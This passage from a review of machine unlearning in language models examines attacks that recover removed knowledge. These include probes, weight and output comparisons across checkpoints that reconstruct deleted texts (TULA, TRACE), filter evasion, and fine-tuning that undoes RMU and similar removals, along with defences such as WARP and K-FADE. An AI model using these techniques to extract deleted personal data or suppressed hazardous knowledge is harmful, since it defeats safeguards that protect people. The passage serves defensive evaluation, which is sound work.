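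To detect whether a fact was changed, the attack also checks whether unusual splits still give the model's current answer. On one standard set of facts with Llama 3, it caught 87% of the changed facts and wrongly flagged 15% of the unchanged ones. Like a membership test, this is useful mainly for checking a fact the attacker already suspects.

These results do not cover the removal methods most common in the literature. All six methods make small, targeted changes to the parts of the model that seem to store a fact, and most were designed to replace a fact with a new one. Baser and colleagues excluded methods based on fine-tuning, in which they include RMU. They argue that such methods mainly suppress outputs and do too much damage to other knowledge.

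The paper's side experiment suggests that the exclusion matters. On Llama 3, 32% of alternative splits could still produce the old answer after editing with a method called MEMIT, compared with 8% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning disturbed neighbouring facts 5.2 times as much as MEMIT did. Repeatedly finding splits that still produced the old answer and editing the model again lowered MEMIT's rate to 9% after three rounds and 4% after four, but raised the disturbance to 6.7 and 8.6 times that of the original MEMIT edit. Fine-tuning therefore had both a lower rate and less disturbance than the three-round version.

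A rate of 8% is not safe either, since two or three of every 30 splits would still give the old answer, although it might no longer be the most common reply. Łucki and colleagues provide some direct evidence on RMU. They forced the model to read the questions one character at a time, and its score hardly changed. It would be a mistake to apply the 38.6% to RMU or NPO, because we cannot infer from these tests how well either method resists Toketive.

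### What a probe can read and what the model can use

A probe is a small model that a tester trains to extract information from another model's activations. If a probe outputs "Ottawa", the information came from either the activations or the probe's own training. Even if the activations contain it, the model's later layers may be unable to use it. A developer could reasonably object that the model has lost any fact that only a probe can extract.

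Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, offer a way to test this. They run a question through the altered model, copy its activations at one layer into the original model, and let the original's remaining layers finish the job. If the original still predicts the answer, the copied activations contained the fact in a form that a language model could use. For comparison, they do the same with a model retrained without the forget set. The share of the knowledge erased at a layer is then

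$$\frac{\text{fall in the answer's log-probability, using the altered model's activations}}{\text{fall in the answer's log-probability, using the retrained model's activations}}$$

In one example, the answer was "historical fiction", and the developer's method was a form of DPO that favours "I don't know". Patching in the retrained model's activations at layer 9 lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.346, while patching in the altered model's lowered it by 0.039, so by this measure about 11% of the knowledge was gone. The logit lens, scored on the same scale, indicated that all of it was gone at that layer. Over all relevant layers, the erased share was 80% by the logit lens and 21% by patching.

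Lee and colleagues explain that the removal had distorted the activations so that the fixed output matrix could no longer decode them, while the original model's later layers could still correct for the distortion. This is the reverse of the developer's objection, because the readout found nothing although the information was usable. RMU is a starker case, since the logit lens recovered almost nothing from it but subtracting a direction recovered everything.

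Patching held up well in a broader test by Lee and colleagues, which used 30 small models that had learned TOFU's forget set and 30 that had not. Given one random model from each group, patching correctly identified the one that had learned the set 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit lens and 65% for a measure of overall activation similarity. The low score for similarity is a reason for caution about *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, which infers from barely changed early activations that the knowledge there is largely intact.

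But patching doesn't fully answer the developer either, because the altered model's own later layers may still be unable to use the information, even though patching shows that the original model's later layers can. Patching also requires the original model, which someone who has downloaded only the altered model's weights may not have.

An attacker who holds the weights can use a probe, and a fact is just as useful to them whether the model or an attached decoder writes it out. The decoders that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained worked even on models unlearned with RMU that had done well against simpler probes, which only pick among the options in a multiple-choice question.

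The strength of this reply depends on what data the attacker has to train the probe. A stranger looking for one person's phone number is unlikely to have anything like the deleted questions and answers that Reisizadeh and colleagues used. Someone interested in a field of biology could write training questions from published papers, but they might then do better to fine-tune the model. Training the same decoder on a model that never learned the material would show how much of the result comes from the training examples alone.

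If probes can help an attacker, a developer may want to train the model against them. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this with PARS, a method that repeatedly trains probes on several layers and then changes the model to make them fail. They then briefly retrained the altered models on a small part of the deleted text from the *MUSE* news articles. The score for verbatim memorization recovered to 26.8 after PARS, compared with 41.5 after NPO. The scores for questions about the content were closer, at 45.3 after PARS and 50.1 after NPO. So at least some of what the probes could detect was also helping the model to relearn.

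Training against a probe can also produce a model that passes the test but retains the knowledge. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) points out that a simple probe reads only one direction at each depth, so a developer can erase what it reads and leave the rest of the activations alone. The paper presents this as an advantage because the model keeps its other abilities. It is a problem for an auditor, though, because the fact may remain in directions the probe doesn't read, and finding it would require a different kind of probe.

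## Access to the model before and after removal

An attacker with two-checkpoint access has the model from before a removal and the model from after it. The pair can reveal things that neither version shows clearly alone. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees, €52,000. One of them leaves, and the company publishes the average for the remaining nine, €50,000. Neither figure gives away what the tenth employee earned, but anyone with both can work it out:

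$$10 \times 52{,}000 - 9 \times 50{,}000 = 70{,}000$$

Comparing a language model before and after removal shows mostly the effect of the removal, because nearly all the knowledge in the two versions is the same and cancels out. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the difference between two sets of weights to recognize questions about topics that developers had removed. They detected between 36% and 95% of these questions, depending on the model, without seeing any of the data used for the removal.

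### From classifiers to language models

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) describes a "snapshot attacker", who queries a language model before and after an update and tries to recover the texts that the update added or removed. Much of the later work on removal dealt with classifiers, which label inputs instead of writing text. Du and colleagues credit an early attack to Chen and colleagues, who in 2021 trained many pairs of models, one from before a record was removed and one from after. They then trained another classifier on both models' predictions to tell removed records from records the models had never seen.

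*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) showed that attackers could recover more than membership. An attacker with the weights from before and after removal could reconstruct features of the deleted data, and a user who saw only the predictions could infer its label.

Du and colleagues applied both kinds of attack to text with TULA, the Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack. They still attacked classifiers, but ones they had built from language models with 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters. The classifiers predicted from a comment whether its writer was young or old, or had a high or low income.

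The simpler form of TULA is a membership test. The attacker submits a text to the model before and after removal and measures how much the text's score changes. A large change suggests that the developer removed that text, because removing other texts should hardly affect its score. The table shows how many removed texts the attacker identified on average before making a second mistake, in a test with 64 texts.

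| Score the attacker compares | After retraining | After gradient ascent | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 27.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Confidence | 4.6 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| Log-odds | 4.5 | 18.2 | 21.8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that retraining is more vulnerable than approximate methods in this setting, but this is true only for the score in the first row. With the other two scores, retraining was the least exposed of the three methods. An attacker who could pick the best score for each method would still do best against retraining, but would have to find out which score that was.

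An attacker with both sets of weights can try to reconstruct a deleted text they have never seen. The TULA attack starts with random numbers in place of the text and computes how the removal method would have changed the old weights if those numbers had been the deleted text. It then adjusts the numbers until the computed change points in the same direction as the real one. When the developer had removed one text out of 1,000 by gradient ascent, the attack recovered about 81% of the text's words from one model and 44% from the other. The attacker has to know the removal method, and the reported reconstructions cover four approximate methods but not retraining.

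### Extrapolating from two predictions

The attack by Wu and colleagues targets models that write text, and it works even when the knowledge was removed by retraining. It needs only output probabilities, but from the model both before and after removal.

Suppose a deleted medical record contains the words "diagnosed with asthma", and the attacker knows the record up to "with". Both versions then give probabilities for the next token:

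| Next token | Before removal | After removal | Attack's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| asthma (token A) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| diabetes (token B) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The old model gives "diabetes" a higher probability than "asthma", perhaps because "diabetes" is common in the other records. But the removal cut the probability of "asthma" to a sixth of its earlier value and slightly raised that of "diabetes", which suggests that the deleted record contained "asthma".

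Wu and colleagues turn this intuition into a formula. Let $q$ be the probability of a token according to the deleted texts alone, which is what the attacker wants to know. They assume that the old model is a blend of the new model and $q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} \propto p_{\text{after}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; q^{\,\lambda}$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger the more the old model trained on the deleted texts. Taking logarithms, solving for $q$ and writing $w$ for $1/\lambda$ gives, up to a constant that is the same for every token,

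$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}})$$

With $w = 1$, this is the old model's prediction. A larger $w$ moves the result beyond the old model's prediction, further from the new model's. With $w = 2$, the score becomes $p_{\text{before}}^2 / p_{\text{after}}$, which is $0.30^2/0.05 = 1.80$ for "asthma" and $0.40^2/0.45 \approx 0.36$ for "diabetes". These scores are not probabilities, so they can exceed 1. "Asthma" scores higher here, and would at any $w$ above about 1.15, although the old model gave "diabetes" the higher probability.

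Dividing by a tiny $p_{\text{after}}$ can give an absurd token a high score. A token whose probability fell from one in a million to one in ten trillion would score 10, higher than "asthma", although differences between such small probabilities are mostly noise. The attack therefore ignores every token that is less than 1/100,000 as likely as the old model's most likely token, according to that model. In the example, this cut-off is 0.000004, which excludes the absurd token. The attacker adds the highest-scoring remaining token to the text and repeats the process.

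Wu and colleagues tested the attack on two small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. In the table, an extraction counts only if the output contains every word of the missing text in the right order.

| Deleted data | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MUSE* news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| *MUSE* news | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
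| TOFU authors | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

They also deleted 100 invented patient records from a model trained on 1,000. They recovered 14 of the deleted records verbatim using the old version alone, and 21 using both versions.

The better the old model had memorized the texts, the smaller the gain. Llama had memorized the news articles better than Phi, so the comparison added less for Llama. When Wu and colleagues trained Phi on the articles for longer, the gain shrank for Phi too.

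These results assume that the attacker already knows the first half of each news sentence or, on TOFU, the question. Such partial knowledge is plausible with medical records, but somebody who has half of every sentence in a news article has probably seen the whole article. The attacker also needs a good value of $w$. Wu and colleagues used 2.0 for Phi and 1.4 for Llama, which worked well when they compared the output with the deleted texts. A real attacker doesn't have those texts and would have to estimate $w$ on other data.

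"Retraining" also has a narrow meaning here. Both versions started from the same public model and went through the training data two or three times, one with the deleted part and one without it. Two large models trained from scratch would also differ in other ways, such as their random starting weights, so comparing them would probably be noisier.

The attack gained less when the developer had used an approximate method. Out of 400 deleted TOFU answers, the old Phi model alone gave up 28. Adding the retrained version raised this to 48, but adding a version altered by gradient ascent raised it only to 29, and one altered by NPO to 32. Wu and colleagues attribute this to damage. The attack uses the new version as a guide to what the old one would have predicted without the deleted texts, and gradient ascent had ruined that guide. (They also used a smaller $w$ for the approximate methods, so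 the comparison isn't entirely clean.)

### Reconstructing a text without its opening

*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs no part of the deleted text. The attacker has the model's weights from before and after the removal and tries to recover the deleted text word for word.

The attack begins with the embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each token in its vocabulary. A removal usually changes the embeddings of the tokens it trains on and leaves the others unchanged, so subtracting the old embeddings from the new ones gives the attacker a shortlist of words that may appear in the deleted text. Some models, such as Qwen2.5-3B, also use the same numbers to predict the next token, so every embedding changes a little. For these models, the attack keeps the 6,000 tokens that changed the most.

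The attacker then has to put the words in order. For this, the attack uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. Removal raises the perplexity of the deleted text far more than that of other texts, so the attack looks for word sequences with a high score on

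$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{after}}(x) - \text{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)^{A}}$$

The numerator is large for texts that the new model predicts much worse than the old one, and the denominator lowers the score of gibberish, which both models predict badly. With $A = 2$, a sentence whose perplexity rises from 2 to 20 scores $18/4 = 4.5$. An ordinary sentence that goes from 5 to 6 scores 0.04, and a string of random words that goes from 1,000 to 3,000 scores 0.002. In the actual attack, $A$ grows with the length of the text, because even a model that has memorized a sentence predicts its first few words poorly.

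The search extends many candidate openings one token at a time and keeps the best. At first it keeps a varied set so that it doesn't find the same text repeatedly. It completes each opening later.

On TOFU, with LLaMA2-7B and gradient ascent, TRACE reconstructed 95% of the deleted texts exactly. The same search found only 28.75% when it ranked candidates by the old model's perplexity alone, though it still used both versions of the model to build the shortlist. In a test on news articles, the attack recovered the sentence "It feels like a process which has now passed its best before date", while the baseline's closest result was an unrelated sentence about drug deaths in Scotland.

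The conditions favoured the attacker in some respects. The old models had trained on each text five times, and the developer removed only eight texts at a time. When the developer removed 128 texts at once by gradient ascent, TRACE still recovered 71%. The score also counts how many deleted texts appear somewhere in the attacker's output without penalising wrong reconstructions, so an attacker would still have to work out which sentences were correct.

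The attack also works without the weights, but it recovers fewer texts. If both versions return probabilities for every token, the attacker can skip the shortlist and search the whole vocabulary. On news articles removed with NPO from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, this recovered 55% of the texts, compared with 76.25% with the weights. The old model had trained on the articles for five epochs, or passes through the data. With four epochs, the figures were 27.5% and 51.25%. Compressing the released new model by rounding its weights to four bits did not change the number of texts TRACE recovered.

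The attack did far worse against retraining. With TinyLlama and four epochs, it recovered 5% of the texts, compared with 51.25% after NPO. One likely reason is that retraining changes the embeddings of nearly every word in the training data, so the shortlist no longer singles out the deleted texts. Comparing the two versions of the model may have contributed little even to the 5%. *TRACE* gives no baseline for this case, but with the same model and five epochs, ranking by the old version alone recovered between 3.75% and 17.5%, depending on the removal method.

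### How a retrained model can fail

If a developer retrains a model without a text, the new weights would not depend on what that text said. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The retrained versions completed the deleted news sentences only 0.4% and 1.3% of the time, presumably where the ending was easy to guess. Yet the attacker extracted more than twice as many sentences with the retrained Phi model than without it.

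In the salary example, the average for the nine remaining employees would be the same whatever the tenth had earned, so nobody can learn the tenth salary from it alone. Only someone who also has the average for all ten can work out that salary, by subtracting the total for the nine from the total for the ten. Similarly, someone who has the old model can use the retrained model to see what the old one would have predicted without the deleted text.

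The same point has a general form. Let $X$ be the deleted text, $M_b$ and $M_a$ the models before and after, and $I$ the amount of information that one thing gives about another. Then

$$I(X; M_b, M_a) = I(X; M_b) + I(X; M_a \mid M_b)$$

The last term is the information about the text that the new model adds for someone who has the old one. It can be positive even when the new model alone gives no information about the text, so that $I(X; M_a) = 0$.

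So a retrained model's failure on this test isn't evidence that the removal was incomplete, because no other new model could depend less on the deleted text. The same model would pass if the attacker had no access to the old version, so the test measures the effect of letting someone have both versions. Wu and colleagues seem to have moved towards this view. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the attack "compromises even exact unlearning". The published version, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, limits the claim to deployments that expose the probabilities of both models.

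The harm done by the second release should therefore be measured against what the attacker could extract from the old model alone, which they already had. By this measure, releasing the retrained Llama model exposed about five more news sentences in every hundred, and releasing the retrained Phi model exposed about twelve more. The 43.8% figure for Llama includes 38 sentences in every hundred that the attacker could already extract before the removal, so reporting it without the baseline would overstate the harm.

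Even the extra five or twelve may not depend on the new release. Llama 2 and Phi-1.5 were public before Wu and colleagues trained them on the news articles, and those public versions had not been trained on the deleted text either. Testing whether an attacker could do as well with the public version as with the retrained model would be more useful than another benchmark, because success would mean that the attack was possible from the start and the removal added no risk.

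Wu and colleagues gave the same half-sentences to the attacker with one version of the model and to the attacker with two, so both knew where to look. In practice, an attacker with only the old model doesn't know which of its many memorized texts a person wanted deleted. Comparing the two versions can point to those texts, which are more likely to be worth reading because somebody asked to have them removed. The old-model baseline can miss this advantage, and the large gap between TRACE and its baseline comes partly from it.

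A developer choosing between removal methods needs a different baseline, a retrained model paired with the same old version. This pair shows how much even an ideal removal would leak, and any leakage beyond that comes from the method. In the *TRACE* tests, NPO did far worse than this baseline, at 51.25% against 5%. But Wu and colleagues found that retraining leaked more than NPO. TRACE exploits the small, concentrated changes that approximate methods make to the weights and the higher perplexity they give the deleted text, while Wu and colleagues' attack works better when the new model still predicts well. We can't yet rank removal methods by how much they leak to an attacker with both versions, because the ranking depends on the attack.

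### Who has the old version

An attacker can compare the model before and after removal only if they can get the old version. Zheng and colleagues expect operators to overwrite the old version immediately, and say that compliance typically requires this. They still designed attacks that use only the new version to infer which class of images an operator removed.

The clearest exception is a model that people have already downloaded. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 modified versions of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The makers of those versions had copies of the weights, which Meta can't overwrite. The developer of such a model has to assume that any attacker who wants the old version has it.

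Wu and colleagues' attacker may have saved probabilities from an earlier attempt. These are enough for a membership test like TULA's, which needs only one number per text, but they help less with Wu and colleagues' own attack. Suppose the earlier attempt followed the old model's most probable tokens and continued from "diabetes". If the comparison now points to "asthma", the attacker needs the old model's probabilities after "asthma", which they never saved and can no longer request. Saved outputs would therefore help most up to the first token where the comparison changes the answer, unless the attacker had explored many alternatives in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not have saved enough.

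Operators may also keep old versions. According to *TRACE*, this is commonly done so that a company can return to an earlier model if the new one has problems, and so that auditors can check what changed. *TRACE* lists engineers, platform operators and auditors among the possible attackers. Du and colleagues add business partners who run their own copy of the weights. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, every participant may routinely receive each new version.

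Zheng and colleagues' claim and the one in *TRACE* are both about normal practice, and neither comes with figures on what operators do. They also concern different people. Overwriting the model on a public server stops new users from comparing versions, and this is likely to be enough for a chatbot whose weights have never left the company. It does nothing about an employee with access to the archive. For that employee, an old snapshot may be the last remaining copy of the data, if the company has deleted the original records but not the model that memorized them. (Whether a deletion request covers stored snapshots is a legal matter.)

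But some of the better tests of removal need the snapshots. Lee and colleagues' patching test, for example, runs the altered model's activations through the original model. A company that destroys the original at once protects people against comparison attacks but makes it harder for anyone to check later whether the removal worked.

### Hiding the difference

If an attacker may have both versions, a developer can try to make the comparison less informative, most obviously by adding noise during the removal. When Wu and colleagues added enough noise during retraining to reduce their attack's success to about that of an attack on the old model alone, the new model was barely better on the retained data than it had been before any fine-tuning. Training on unrelated data as well, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, only slightly reduced the leak. In the *TRACE* experiments, noise cut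 the similarity between reconstructed and deleted texts from 0.88 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also weakened the removal.

In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) propose moving the weights without changing the model's predictions, which is possible because many different sets of weights produce the same output. If a signal passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, the network multiplies it by 6. Changing the weights to 4 and 1.5 gives the same result. WARP makes many such moves during the removal, so an attacker who subtracts the old weights from the new ones sees the effect of the removal mixed with a large change unrelated to the deleted data. WARP also chooses the moves so that the deleted examples have less influence on the weights in later steps of the removal.

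Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six removal methods on image models. They measured how much better than chance an attacker could tell deleted images from ones the model had never seen. They report that WARP reduced this advantage by up to 64% for an attacker who sees outputs and up to 92% for one who has the weights of both versions. The 92% figure looks too high, because in that case the attacker's chance of ranking a deleted image above an unseen one fell from 65.9% to 53.3%. Since 50% is chance, the advantage fell by 79%. The 64% figure comes from an attack that queries only the new version, so it doesn't show how well WARP protects against an attacker who compares the outputs of both versions.

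The benefit also varied a lot. For the method with the 92% figure, the advantage of an attacker who saw only outputs fell by just 4%.

One of the six methods lost about one percentage point of accuracy, and the others lost less or gained slightly. Removal took about 27% longer on average, but a faster approximation cut most of the extra time.

A defence that relies on hidden moves may fail against someone who knows about them, so Maheri and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to reconstruct an image and work out the moves at the same time. When the range of possible moves was narrow, this attacker did better than one who ignored the defence. The extra knowledge no longer helped when the range was as wide as in the main reconstruction tests.

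Maheri and colleagues leave language models to future work, and WARP would probably protect them less. A change to the weights that leaves every prediction unchanged can't hide anything from Wu and colleagues' attack, which uses only predictions. It could make TRACE's shortlist less useful by changing all the embeddings, but the attacker could then search the whole vocabulary, which still recovered 55% of the texts in the TinyLlama test. WARP is also designed for approximate methods that adjust the old weights step by step, so it doesn't address the leak from a retrained model.

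Differential privacy, a way of training with noise that limits how much any single record can affect the result, could in principle protect both the original model and the version after removal. But Maheri and colleagues point out that the existing guarantees for removal require the developer to have trained the original model this way too, and that they rest on mathematical assumptions that deep networks don't satisfy. A developer who first considers differential privacy when a deletion request arrives is too late, because the original model has already been released.

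## Models served by their developer

A developer who keeps a model's weights and serves the model only through an interface can argue for a fairly modest standard of removal:

1. Outsiders can reach the model only through the interface.
2. Knowledge inside a model does harm only when it comes out.
3. Testers can find the prompts that attackers will find.

If all of this is true, the developer should test the system that people actually use, including its filters, and need not worry about what remains in the weights. The model could still store the capital of Canada, for example, as long as the service never output it.

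The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. The last premise is easy to overlook, but without it a clean test result is weak evidence about what attackers will be able to do next year.

### Ways around the interface

The clearest exception to interface-only access is hosted fine-tuning. A customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and serves that copy to the customer. The customer never receives the weights but decides what changes them. (This customer has no place in the grid of access levels given earlier, which assumes that anyone who can change the weights can also read them.)

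Removal changes only one version of a model. If the developer still offers an earlier version to customers who built products on it, anyone who can use that version can ask it for the deleted fact. Li and colleagues suggest giving everyday users the altered model and keeping the unrestricted original available to approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. This is a reasonable way to avoid hurting people who need the knowledge for defence, but an attacker could then reach the original with a stolen account, and no test of the altered model would reveal this. Someone with access to both versions could also compare them.

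Weights that a developer keeps private can also be leaked or stolen, and the developer can't repair a stolen copy. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, include leaked models among those that testers should attack through the weights, and cite a RAND Corporation report on preventing the theft of weights. If a model had a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance over five years would be almost 10%.

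A developer doesn't necessarily have reason to spend heavily on removal that withstands a thief, because a thief who can reach the altered model can often reach the original too, and would take that instead. Durable removal helps against theft only if the developer has deleted the original or guards it better than the copies on its public servers. Similarly, an employee who can run the model without its filters has more access than any customer, but one who can open the archive holding the original has no need to attack the altered model.

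If the developer later decides to publish the weights, it would have to test again with attacks that use them, because tests through the interface can't support that decision. Developers haven't always done this. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no attacks on weights or activations.

### Harm without a leaked answer

The premise that knowledge does harm only once a model outputs it is much stronger, especially for dangerous abilities, because instructions that nobody can get out of a model don't help anyone build a weapon.

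Personal information is less straightforward because an odd refusal alone can reveal a secret, as in Au and colleagues' example of the clinical assistant.

"Output" also has to include everything the model does. A model that can send emails or run code may, for example, disclose a home address in an email, which a filter on chat replies doesn't check.

### Whether filters count

Some researchers exclude filters from knowledge removal by definition. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* leaves out Embedding-Corrupted Prompts because that method puts a filter in front of the model and doesn't change the weights. This is the right choice for a paper about what the weights contain, although the method outperforms the others. But a developer who claims only that "our service will not give out this address" can fairly count a filter toward that claim, as long as nobody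 later restates the claim as "this address has been removed from our model".

A test of the whole system doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the filter. Suppose some set of prompts gets an address out of the model 10% of the time, and the filter misses 5% of those replies. The service then leaks the address in 0.5% of attempts. If an attacker asks for the address spelled backwards and the filter can't recognize it, the rate could rise to 10%. It would also rise if the developer loosened the filter because customers complained, or left it out of a new product. A developer who had tested only the whole system wouldn't know how much any of these changes would raise the rate.

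The developer should run the tests twice, first with the filters on and then with them off. The first result measures the risk from the current service, and the second shows what would happen if the filters failed.

### The attacker RMU was designed for

The dispute over RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector, shows why a developer has to describe the service exactly. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes RMU as assuming only black-box access. The paper by Li and colleagues supports this, as it assumes that attackers who use the interface get output tokens and logits but no activations.

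Their robustness test also fits that attacker. They ran GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model answer, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. They tested Yi-34B before and after removing knowledge with CUT, a method closely related to RMU. GCG got the answers out of the original model in fewer than 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one GPU, the altered model was still producing gibberish. The test covered only two questions, though, and later researchers found strings that worked on an RMU model.

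In July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai reported in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that they could undo much of RMU by subtracting one direction per subject from the activations. This restored about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. One of RMU's designers replied in a comment that the RMU paper had focused mostly on hosted fine-tuning, where the customer trains the model first and the developer applies the removal afterwards. A diagram in the RMU paper supports this account. It includes harmful fine-tuning among the attacks and places the removal just before the developer serves the model.

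It matters a great deal whether the developer removes a fact before or after a customer's training. Suppose the developer removes the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital, and a customer then orders training on a thousand trivia questions about capital cities. That training may bring the fact back, and the customer gets the model without any further removal. A tester can check for this by training the altered model and seeing whether the fact returns.

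If the developer removes "Ottawa" after every training run a customer orders, the customer can't use more training to undo the removal, because the developer will repeat it before the customer can query the model. To test this service, one would train the model, apply the removal and then try to extract the fact with prompts.

The fine-tuning attacks described so far train the model after the removal. They are therefore not evidence that RMU fails in the setting its designer described. But the paper's own experiments are not much evidence that it succeeds there. They altered Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B as their makers had released them, whereas a hostile customer would have prepared the model first, perhaps by teaching it hazardous material that the developer's forget set doesn't cover. The removal might also ruin what an honest customer had paid to train. In the comment, the designer wrote that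 the paper had examined only GCG and probing. (A later comment adds that the paper also demonstrated, and acknowledged, RMU's weakness against attackers with the weights.)

### Removing the knowledge again after each training run

Running a full removal for every customer could take a lot of compute. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to use less, by storing the change that a removal makes to the weights and applying it again later.

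Their removal method, K-FADE, repeats a step of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L_F(\theta)$$

Here $L_F$ rises as the forget set becomes less probable, its gradient $\nabla L_F$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The matrix $G$ measures how much a change to the weights would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. Suppose that two weights are equally useful for making "Ottawa" less probable, but that $G$ is 1 for one of them and 100 for the other, because changing the second would disturb many other predictions. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ moves the first weight 100 times as far. (The real matrix would be far too large to store, so the method approximates it.)

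On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.3% to 30.1% and the cybersecurity score from 44.7% to 27.7%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU's scores were similar, but K-FADE disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions a little over half as much as RMU did. Still, when asked a school biology question, how a virus enters a host cell, the model altered by K-FADE produced brackets and the word "Ant" over and over.

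McKinney and colleagues then trained all the weights of the altered models for 200 steps, with eight examples per step, which restored nearly all of the biology score. Even training on Wikipedia text returned the RMU model to its original score. K-FADE withstood training on Wikipedia better than the other methods did, but it did not withstand training on biology papers, even ones without hazardous content.

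The stored change was more useful. The developer takes the difference between the weights after and before the removal and adds it to the customer's version:

$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{customer}} + (\theta_{\text{removed}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

If the removal lowered a weight from 2.0 to 1.4, the stored change is −0.6. If the customer's training leaves that weight at 2.3, the developer adds the stored change and serves the model with the weight at 1.7. This takes one addition per weight and no further training.

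Reapplying the change lowered the biology score again, even in models trained on part of the forget set, but it restored only some of the original effect. It worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or another method, ELM. The paper charts the scores after reapplication without giving exact figures. The score was 30.1% after the original removal and returned to nearly 64% without reapplication.

This is promising for hosted fine-tuning, but the evidence is limited. None of the three training sets was designed to survive reapplication, and a hostile customer who knew about the policy might design one that was. The developer would also have to check that the addition doesn't damage the customer's own training.

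### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for unknown prompts

Even a service with no fine-tuning, no old versions and perfect security relies on testers finding the prompts that attackers will find. There is reason to doubt that they can, because GCG failed against RMU before a modified version of the same search succeeded.

Che and colleagues propose testing such models with stronger attacks than any customer could carry out. They compare this to designing a building to bear several times its expected load. If a model withstands someone who can change its weights, it will probably also withstand someone who can only send it prompts.

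To see whether this works, they removed hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods and saved eight checkpoints for each method. Adding one model released by other researchers brought the total to 65. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of attack on the activations or weights. Each prompt attack had to use the same string for every question, which makes it less likely that the string supplied the answers.

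The table shows WMDP biology scores for the original model and for the best checkpoint from each of four of the methods. RR (representation rerouting) pushes activations on the forbidden subject away from their original direction, and TAR trains the model to withstand fine-tuning.

| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
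| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR resisted attack best, but it badly damaged the model, whose conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

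Fine-tuning was also quick. One training step on 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Feng and colleagues warn that some tests of removal put substantial new information into the model, but those excerpts contained at most about 33,000 tokens, and it's hard to believe that they taught the model the answers. (The paper states that all its fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Its own list of settings includes some with 50 steps and 400 examples.)

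Che and colleagues also found that several attacks on the weights or activations predicted, to some extent, which models are most vulnerable to prompts. Models that recovered more knowledge after training on Wikipedia text, after losing 15% of their weights, or after small changes to their activations also tended to recover more under prompt attacks. For the Institute's attack, the correlations were weaker, and only training on Wikipedia text and removing weights remained clearly predictive.

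The practical gain from including other kinds of attack was modest. Predicting the success of the best prompt attack from four attacks gave a correlation of 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when other kinds were allowed. The other kinds didn't consistently help predict the success of the average prompt attack. However, the prompt attacks were very similar to one another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so each was easy to predict from the rest. Testers worry about truly new attacks, which might not be easy to predict.

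These results are limited in two ways. All 65 models came from one original, and most were checkpoints from the same eight training runs, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent tests. Predictions were also mostly weak for a different set of biology questions, which the Institute wrote.

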